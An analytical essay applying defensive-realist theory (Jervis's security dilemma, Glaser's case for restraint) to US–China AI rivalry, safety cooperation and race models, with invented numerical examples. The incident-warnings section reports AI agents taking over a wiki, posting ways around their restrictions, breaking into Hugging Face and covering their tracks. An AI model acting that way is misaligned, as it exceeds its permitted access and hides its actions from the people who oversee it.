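Some defensive realists start from much the same premises as Mearsheimer but conclude that rivals should often cooperate. They think the danger of anarchy varies a great deal with geography and technology, and that a state can make itself less safe by building more weapons. The American political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser developed much of this argument.

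### Jervis's security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, begins with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody is tempted to cheat. A hunter may still leave because he suspects that someone else is about to, and if he says so, the others become more likely to leave too. Similarly, two states that would both rather disarm can stay armed because each suspects that the other won't disarm.

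The security dilemma adds to the problem, because one state's precautions often endanger another. Individuals within a country rarely face this problem, since they can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and a navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

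How much this matters depends partly on what a state would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans disagreed about whether they were in that position when they debated rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets had the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The argument over whether the United States can safely slow its AI development is much the same.

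Jervis then picks out two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents. If the rival adds 100 million dollars, the state adds 50 million, the rival responds with 25 million, and the race dies out after about 200 million in total. If it costs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the responses are 120, 144 and 173 million, and they keep growing. In a crisis, the advantage also determines whether a state that expects war should strike first or wait.

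The other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If so, states content with what they have can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking. Forts are clearly defensive because they can't move, but most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which have to wait for enemy planes to arrive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

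Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous. Even states that only want to be safe behave like aggressors, and crises easily turn into wars. | The security dilemma is milder. Rivals of similar strength can often both be safe. |
| Preparations look different | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may still pay. There is some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

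Jervis thought that most of history was closest to the top right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they were in the top left. They remembered Bismarck's quick and easy victories and expected whoever attacked first to win the next war. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought Europe would have been in the bottom right if its leaders had understood this.

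Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offense and defense. Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on being able to retaliate, and a shield against missiles counts as offensive because it would remove the other side's ability to do so. Missile submarines were hard to find, and Jervis thought their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so each side could build as many submarines as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

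*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a less simple pattern than the table shows. The two states in its model do best when defence has a large advantage, but as attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again. If attack starts out very strong, a small improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

### Glaser's case for restraint

*Structural Realism in a more complex world* (Glaser, 2003) argues that a state looking after itself should consider every way of becoming safer, including holding back and setting up institutions. Realists often treat arming as the natural form of self-help. Glaser had already expressed his idea in the subtitle of a mid-1990s article, "Cooperation as Self-Help".

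A build-up strengthens a state's forces, but it also frightens the state's rival, which may arm in turn or become more willing to fight. If the rival's reaction does more harm than the new weapons do good, the build-up makes the state less safe. Glaser, in *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, gives three examples: Germany's naval race with Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's naval race with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to put several warheads on each missile from the 1970s.

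The reason is easiest to see with the missiles. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, it uses up two missiles for each one it destroys, so striking first leaves it worse off. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five missiles with one. Once both sides have such missiles, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. (In 1993 Washington and Moscow agreed to get rid of their land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but the treaty never took effect.)

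In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser accepts that arming may be a state's best option, even at the risk of war, if its situation is dangerous enough. The right choice depends on the state's own aims, the material conditions, and what it knows about its rival's aims. Some rivals are greedy and want to expand, while others want only to be secure. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) argues that deterrence, the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, is too simple for an insecure one because of the security dilemma.

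Restraint can help a government find out which kind of rival it faces. Suppose Washington thinks China is equally likely to be greedy or to want only security. It proposes a limit on both sides that a security-seeking China would accept 80% of the time and a greedy China 20% of the time. If China accepts, Washington should raise its estimate that China wants only security from 50% to 80%. The test works only if the limit would deny a greedy state something it wants.

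In 2011 Glaser was fairly optimistic about the United States and China, because the Pacific and nuclear weapons would let each protect its vital interests as China rose. He makes a similar argument in a book published in December 2025. But he thinks the real danger comes from East Asia's territorial disputes, and he wants Washington to end its security commitments to Taiwan, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025). Many Americans would consider that a large sacrifice, and most of the harm would fall on Taiwan.

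### The offensive-realist reply

Offensive realists answer that states can fake signals, and that even honest signals go out of date. If a greedy China would accept the proposed limit 70% of the time to look harmless, its acceptance should raise Washington's estimate that China is not greedy only from 50% to 53%. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, and does not find the balance between attack and defence a useful concept. Jervis himself accepts that intentions can change.

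In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) finds that states can safely reveal their motives only under narrow conditions. When defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so a state must make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful. A state can prove this without endangering itself only if others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. But states that are easy to defend have less need to know each other's motives.

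Mearsheimer then raises a problem that would remain even if Glaser's theory were right. Glaser describes how states should behave, and concedes that great powers have often been reckless. The first government to follow his advice would therefore face some reckless rivals, which are harder to deter. On this argument, that government might be wiser to become much stronger than its rivals, and even to consider preventive war against a rising power. This is a good argument against one side disarming by itself, but a weaker one against limits that both sides keep. Mearsheimer also admits that a state that takes the offensive to protect itself may provoke reckless rivals into more aggression, which is close to the danger that worries Glaser.

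Rosato (2026) concludes in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma and therefore almost always compete. The historical record gives this some support. Jervis acknowledged that treaties banning offensive weapons were rare, citing the Washington naval agreements of the 1920s and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as examples.

Jervis did not attribute every rivalry to the security dilemma. Gavin, in *Introduction*, remembers being stunned to realise that Jervis had argued the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two governments want incompatible things, as Washington and Beijing may over Taiwan, reassurance can prevent some misunderstandings but will not settle the dispute.

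The objection about intentions is strong, but it applies to only part of Glaser's case. Even if two states assumed the worst about each other, both could be safer without missiles that give an advantage to whoever fires first.

### Where AI fits in Jervis's scheme

An AI model that finds flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. In August 2025, the finalists in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used AI systems to find 54 planted flaws and repair 43 of them. An inspector examining such a system could not tell whether its owner meant to break into networks or protect them. That puts AI in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive preparations look alike.

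It is harder to say whether AI favors attack or defense. An attacker needs only one unfixed software flaw, and a hospital may take months to install a patch. But a software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, which an outsider usually can't do. The answer may differ between cyberattacks, drones and biological weapons, and may change as models improve. Governments misjudged the balance between offense and defense before both world wars, when they had far more experience with the weapons involved than they now have with AI. Glaser is optimistic partly because the Pacific separates the two countries, but an ocean doesn't protect against cyberattacks. Nuclear weapons, his other reason, still deter an invasion.

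The same AI model can be used for attack and defense, so a treaty banning only "offensive AI" would be very hard to write. When the type of weapon is not informative, Jervis suggests looking at how much a state spends on arms. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on computing power, but that would also slow medical research and ordinary business. Governments could instead restrict how they use AI, for example by keeping it away from nuclear launch systems. That would do much less harm to research and business, though an army might be able to undo the restriction with a software update.

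Concealment is a separate problem. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but not the model running inside the data centre. A spy could carry out a copy of the model on a few hard drives. Jervis hoped that peaceful states would get warning of an attack, but this depended on weapons being slow to build and hard to disguise. A state that can't see what its rival has may prefer to keep a lead in case its estimate is wrong. It will also give its rival little credit for restraint it can't check.

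Even a peaceful government has reasons to hide some of what its AI can do. If it showed a rival the software flaws its AI had found, the rival could fix them. Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise were almost always offensive, so a rival that learned of a secret stock of such flaws would probably assume the government meant to attack.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary*, which examines three Cold War cases, finds that cooperation to reduce nuclear risk is more likely to last when cheating is hard to conceal. Large data centres are hard to hide because they take a long time to build and use a lot of electricity, so a promise to build fewer of them would be easier to believe than a promise not to improve the software. Inspections might make more kinds of restraint believable, but both governments would have to agree to be inspected.

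### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Rivals might also hold back because each fears what the other would do if it didn't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that discovered such a project could start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, might bomb its data centres. Expecting this, neither state would try for dominance. They thought the United States and China were already in roughly this position, and governments should make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

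The proposal requires no trust, which should appeal to an offensive realist, but it makes several assumptions:

1. Each state can see a dangerous project early enough to act.
2. Sabotage would set the project back a long way, and its owner could not hide, protect or quickly rebuild it.
3. Both sides have a similar idea of what counts as a bid for dominance.
4. The threat is believable, because a state would rather risk retaliation than let its rival succeed.
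5. A state that holds back can expect its rival to leave it alone.

Critics have questioned most of these assumptions. AI improves gradually, so there may be no clear point at which to act, and a software breakthrough might not require any new building that a satellite could see. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model held elsewhere. Bombing another nuclear power's territory could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The threat might also encourage governments to work in secret, or to rush to finish before anyone could stop them. Defenders reply that deterrence has always left some doubt about where the line is, and that a government unsure of its rival's limits may be more careful.

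Suppose Beijing would count American dominance as a loss of 100, and thinks that sabotage would stop an American project 70% of the time. If it expects to lose 30 on average from retaliation, it should act only if it thinks the project has more than a 43% chance of leading to dominance. By the time the chance looks that high, it may be too late to act, so the threat of sabotage may be hard to believe. If sabotage could be done covertly, with an expected loss of only 5, Beijing should act at any chance above 7%. That might include many ordinary commercial projects, so the threat may be hard to keep within limits.

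The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence is stable because each side's weapons would survive an attack, so neither has to hurry. Deterrence by sabotage requires each side's AI project to be vulnerable, and a rival has to strike before the project succeeds. That makes the projects more like the unprotected bombers and missiles that, in Jervis's account, tempt both sides to strike first. Guarding a data centre against spies and hackers looks purely defensive, but it would make sabotage harder and so could alarm a rival in the same way as a missile shield.

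## Which AI safety benefits are shared equally

The relative-gains objection to cooperation applies only when a state's partner would gain more than it does. Some benefits of safer AI may be shared equally, because a bad enough disaster would harm both the United States and China.

### Losses that would fall on both

Suppose a loss of control anywhere would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, and cooperating on safety would make it two percentage points less likely. Each side's expected gain is 20 units. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) The gap between the two gains, W − V in Grieco's formula, is zero, so the agreement is worth 20 to each side no matter how much weight (k) it puts on relative gains.

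A state would see no value in the agreement only if it gave its own gain no weight, as Grieco's stricter rule implies. Such a state would be indifferent between both countries prospering and both being ruined, since neither would be ahead in either case. It would even prefer certain ruin for both to an agreement that left it one unit behind. Realists can't accept this, because they say states worry about relative gains in order to survive.

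*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI, and suggests that joint safety research might therefore succeed even if other initiatives fail. This is reasonable for a system that would threaten everyone, but it doesn't extend to smaller accidents. Suppose a Chinese model might wreck part of China's power grid, and that China would then lose 100 and the United States, through lost trade, 10. Help that reduced the probability of this by ten percentage points would be worth 10 to China and 1 to the United States. Washington should refuse to give it if its k is above 1/9, and a cold-blooded realist might even welcome the accident. The equal-loss argument is therefore strongest for the worst disasters, which nobody has yet experienced.

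*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, each state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows a state down, so each does as little of it as possible. But the formula leaves out disaster, so the states ignore it by assumption. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. That is a reason to discount the disaster, but hardly to leave it out. At 5% a year, a loss ten years away still counts for about 61% of its full value, which would reduce the gain of 20 to about 12. The model also concerns states that slow down alone, but two states can exchange safety knowledge without either slowing down.

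### Capability spillover

The gains stop being equal if shared safety knowledge also makes the rival's AI more capable. Call the rival's extra gain g. The state still gains 20, but its rival gains 20 + g, so the agreement is worth 20 − kg to the state, which accepts if

k < 20/g

When g is 5, the limit is 4, so even a state that weighs the gap three times as heavily as its own gain should sign. If g rises to 40, the limit falls to 0.5, so a moderately fearful state should refuse.

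Knowledge counts towards g only if the rival would not have acquired it anyway. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Diplomats can't give away much by discussing results that those researchers are about to publish.

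Spillover can also reduce the safety gain. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes", which may encourage a driver to go faster. An army that trusts its AI more may put it into more weapons while the AI is still unreliable. Suppose a shared technique makes disaster two points less likely, but more reckless use adds one point back. The safety gain falls to 10 on each side and, with g at 40, the limit on k falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If reckless use adds back both points, nobody is safer, and any state that cares about the gap at all should refuse.

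### When the two governments disagree about the risk

Each government will judge an agreement by its own estimate of how much safer it makes the world. The table shows the highest k at which a state would still accept the agreement, with the loss fixed at 1,000.

| Fall in the chance of disaster, as the state sees it | Limit on k if g is 5 | Limit on k if g is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 8 | 1 |
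| 2 points | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 points | 0.2 | 0.03 |

A government that thinks the danger is remote will refuse to cooperate because of a small spillover, even if it isn't especially afraid of its rival. Its refusal would look like distrust from outside, but the remedy would be better evidence about the risk. Reassurance about the rival's intentions would do little good.

It is hard to tell how much Washington and Beijing disagree. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American documents was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since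 revoked. Governments and companies can also discuss risks they consider very unlikely, so overlap in topics is weak evidence about the numbers in the first column of the table.

More recent Chinese statements suggest different priorities. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, describes an essay published that September by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and more Chinese technology, and did not propose slowing development. China's latest governance framework mentions loss of control, but SCSP thinks the Chinese experts who worry most about it have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

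The less worried side also has an advantage in bargaining. If Washington valued an agreement at 20 and Beijing valued it at 1, Beijing could ask for something in return, such as looser chip controls. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that talks about existential risks must be kept separate from the economic contest for this reason. That may be difficult, since Grieco's theory predicts that states will bargain over side-payments whenever one wants a deal more than the other.

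### Rating the research areas

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on safety research:

1. It could advance the most capable AI systems in general, including their dangerous abilities.
2. It could advance the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

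Only the second is strictly a relative-gains worry, and it corresponds to g. The first would matter even if both sides advanced equally, and the last is closer to the fear of cheating.

They then rate four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

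| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

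Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. They expect cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations to be harder but don't advise against it. Verification is suitable because the parties can agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are the most suitable because they mostly record what both sides already know. They can still be manipulated, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own products.

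The researchers rated the areas by their own judgment and deliberately left the benefits of each area for later work. The omission matters because a state has to weigh the spillover to its rival against its own gain. Suppose a joint protocol is worth 2 to each side and has no spillover, while a new technique for controlling AI is worth 60 to each side and gives the rival another 40. Every state should accept the protocol, but any state with a k below 1.5 should also accept the technique, and would be far safer for it. A government that chose topics only for their low spillover could easily end up with the least useful ones.

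*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities by scientists from several countries, goes somewhat further. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, it includes some risk evaluations, along with verification and standards, among the areas where competitors can benefit from working together.

### Incident warnings

A warning mostly helps the country that receives it. That country can protect its networks and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The sender also benefits, because its rival is less likely to retaliate by mistake.

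For now, Washington might have to send more warnings than it receives. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026. In one, they took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there, including ways to get around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. Neither incident involved a Chinese model. But two incidents are too few to show that American AI is more accident-prone, and similar events in China might not become public.

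A useful warning may have to name a flaw in widely used software before everyone has repaired it, and it gives the rival some idea of what the sender's models can do. But the sender doesn't have to explain how it built them, so g should be small. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University on the American proposal for an incident channel. Sun said that such a system requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first.

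The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how a reporting system should work.

### Evaluation methods

Sharing methods for testing dangerous abilities reveals more that a rival could use, because testers and developers both try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in testing but also greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. A developer could also use a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain expert knowledge that a government would not want to share with anyone.

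Governments can share only part of a test. British and Singaporean institutions have already published general software for running evaluations, and early trials suggest that a secure computer system could run one party's test on another's model while keeping the questions private. Rivals could also share only tests on harmless subjects, such as how often a model gives false or biased answers. Sharing those tests would be safe but would do little to reduce the risk of a man-made pandemic.

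### Alignment techniques

Spillover is probably largest for alignment techniques, the methods for making a model behave as its developer intends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that score higher. This makes models both more obedient and more useful, and RAND notes that it works as well for instilling Communist Party ideology as it does for American values.

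Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also help a rival, though less directly, because a few of its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency helps developers most when they are short of chips, so export controls may make this benefit larger for China than for the United States.

Much depends on whether a technique is already public. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, so an American official who explained it to a Chinese one today would reveal nothing new. The dispute is about unpublished techniques. RAND acknowledges that China's researchers would probably discover most of them eventually, but argues that even a lead of a few months could be important.

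These techniques also do the most to prevent a loss of control, so refusing to share them increases that risk. An American company that found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their developers would have a strong reason to want Chinese companies to use it, even if it improved those companies' products.

### Security practices

Sharing security practices is risky because the partner may be the one trying to steal the models. According to Lim and Kok, three American government agencies formally accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and China denied the accusation. If American companies explained in detail how they guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they might help the people they most want to keep out.

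Both countries would still suffer if terrorists stole a dangerous model from either of them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on general standards for protecting weights while each developer keeps its own arrangements secret. Countries have long done this with encryption, sharing international standards but not keys. China would gain less than the United States from such standards as long as its companies give away the weights of many of their best models.

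Repairing open-source software may be a better subject, because organisations in both countries run the same code and anyone can install the repairs. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a survey in which experts rated twelve possible topics for a dialogue. The specialists in US–China relations rated only two of them above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Brundage and Werner want the American government to pay for such repairs on a large scale, which it could do without an agreement with China. Spies on both sides would lose some of the flaws they rely on, and it is hard to say which side would lose more.

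Chinese technology has already helped a Western company defend itself. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards had stopped closed American models from helping his team fight off the OpenAI agents. The team used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reported.

### Permissive action links

American officials faced a similar choice during the Cold War over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress found bombs on allied aircraft with little to stop someone from using them without permission. The United States shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

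The case for sharing resembled the equal-loss argument. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks. The early locks were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything important about their warheads.

However, a government that trusts its locks may keep more of its weapons ready to fire. The Soviet Union could have done so, but this objection had more influence when American officials considered sharing the technology with Pakistan. They feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk, which means they doubted that V in the formula was positive.

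The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared several of these cases. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he concludes that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter. Engineers can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but they have to work closely together to transfer a complicated one, and each side then risks exposing its secrets. RAND adds that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. It therefore recommends that American specialists get to know their Chinese counterparts now and discuss procedures with them rather than technology.

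The comparison with warhead locks suggests that the two governments could share incident reports and protocols fairly easily, as they could the early locks, but would find it difficult to share unpublished alignment techniques. It is less helpful for judging spillover from safety work to capabilities, because a lock does not make a warhead more destructive.

### Who learns more from safety talks?

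Some Americans think that safety talks mainly help Beijing. China is behind in the most advanced AI, so it has more to learn. Nuclear science offers an uncomfortable precedent. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States led the field when the two countries began to cooperate, and that China was a latecomer "eager to learn". Exchanges between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

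Beijing may also use the talks to air grievances. At the first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side rebuked Washington over its "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). The Americans also used the meeting to complain about China's misuse of AI.

Former American officials reply that Washington learns from the talks too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said that Americans get "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, by talking. Without it, she said, they would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

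This answers an American sceptic well, but it accepts the sceptic's way of thinking and gives Beijing a reason to stay away. Many in China are already suspicious. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a belief among some Chinese observers that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

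The two countries would learn different things from talks because they keep different things secret. American experts can already download and study many of China's best models, but they know less about how Chinese companies test them. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly evaluates its models for extreme risks without publishing the results. Chinese experts can't inspect the weights of the leading American models, and would presumably like to know more about the unreleased ones. Diplomats are unlikely to tell them, because companies hold most of the technical secrets. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the proposed alert system. Leaving companies out limits both the secrets that could leak through the talks and what the talks could achieve.

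Talks could still be worthwhile for Washington even if Beijing learned more from them. Suppose Washington learns something worth 5 from the talks and Beijing learns something worth 10. If that is all the talks produce, Washington should stay away if its k is above 1. If the talks also give each side a safety benefit worth 20, the total gains are 25 and 30, and Washington should take part unless its k is above 5. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against talks that do nothing for safety. The Geneva meeting may have been an example, since official engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years.

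## Agreements to slow or limit AI development

Cooperation is hardest when it involves limits on AI development, because these limits apply directly to the capability that might make one country more powerful than the other. Each government has to consider how much it would give up and how that would affect its chance of becoming the more powerful of the two.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

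A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

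Enmity (e) works much like Grieco's k. If a rival's safe win brought a state 1 and the rival 2, the win would be worth 1 − k(2 − 1), or 1 − k, to the state under Grieco's formula. But e covers every reason a state might mind a rival's success. A government that cared only about its own gain (k = 0) would still have an e above zero if it expected the winner to keep most of the benefits.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. Its rival could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the rival could overtake with a safety level of just under 0.5, and winning would be worth more than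 the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by losing. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is more careful when its lead is bigger and less careful when there is more enmity.

The table uses the model's formulas to give the probability of disaster with two teams, when the largest possible advantage in skill equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

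| Enmity (e) | Neither team knows any skill levels | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge, the probability of disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

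These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that only one team can win, that precautions always slow a team down, and that all teams are equally hostile. It also assumes that teams choose their level of precaution separately, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to be more careful than they would be in a race.

### What a limit does to the odds

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two countries are racing to develop AI. The leader has a 70% chance of winning, and whoever wins has an 80% chance of doing so safely. An agreement to limit development would raise the chance of safety to 95%, but it would also let the other country catch up, so that each had a 50% chance of winning.

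If they race, the leader can expect 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3(1 − e)) = 0.8 − 0.24e. Under the limit it can expect 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5(1 − e)) = 0.95 − 0.475e. The limit is better for the leader if 0.235e is less than 0.15, that is, if e is below about 0.64. A more hostile leader should keep racing, even though that makes a disaster four times as likely.

Suppose a different limit improves safety by the same amount but leaves the odds of winning at 70 to 30. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.95 − 0.285e. For every e from 0 to 1, both the leader and the country behind do better than they would by racing. The table shows each country's expected payoff.

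| | Leader, e = 0.5 | Follower, e = 0.5 | Leader, e = 1 | Follower, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Limit with odds of 50 to 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Limit with odds of 70 to 30 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

So the relative-gains objection to a limit depends on how much the limit shifts the odds of winning, and both sides can accept some shift. Even at an e of 1, the leader should accept any limit that leaves it at least a 59% chance of winning, and the follower should accept any that leaves the leader at most a 75% chance. If the leader's chance falls between those figures, both sides do better under the limit than by racing.

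The result also depends on how much safer the limit makes AI. If it raised the chance of safety only from 80% to 85%, the leader would accept even odds only at an e below about 0.27. If e could go above 1, the follower would be the first to reject a limit that kept the odds at 70 to 30, because at an e above about 1.4 it would on average prefer a disaster to what the limit offered. That preference is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, unless the people in charge think losing the race would destroy them anyway.

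### Who would gain from real limits

The example does not show which actual limits would shift the odds. Computing power is the obvious thing to limit, because training the best models takes a great deal of it and the two countries differ most in how much they have. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this disparity "almost certainly the largest single advantage" the United States has.

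The research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power of individual data centres in H100-equivalents (the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, at about 81,000 in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000, about 18 times as much.

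An agreement should be compared with what would happen without one. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. It reported in June that the record for the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings would take that record to about 5.9 million by early 2028. The table compares three kinds of limit with these projections.

| | Largest American site | Horinger | Ratio |
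|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5,900,000 | 141,000 | 42 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of one million | 1,000,000 | 141,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Freeze at November 2026 levels | 1,475,000 | 81,000 | 18 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 737,500 | 40,500 | 18 to 1 |

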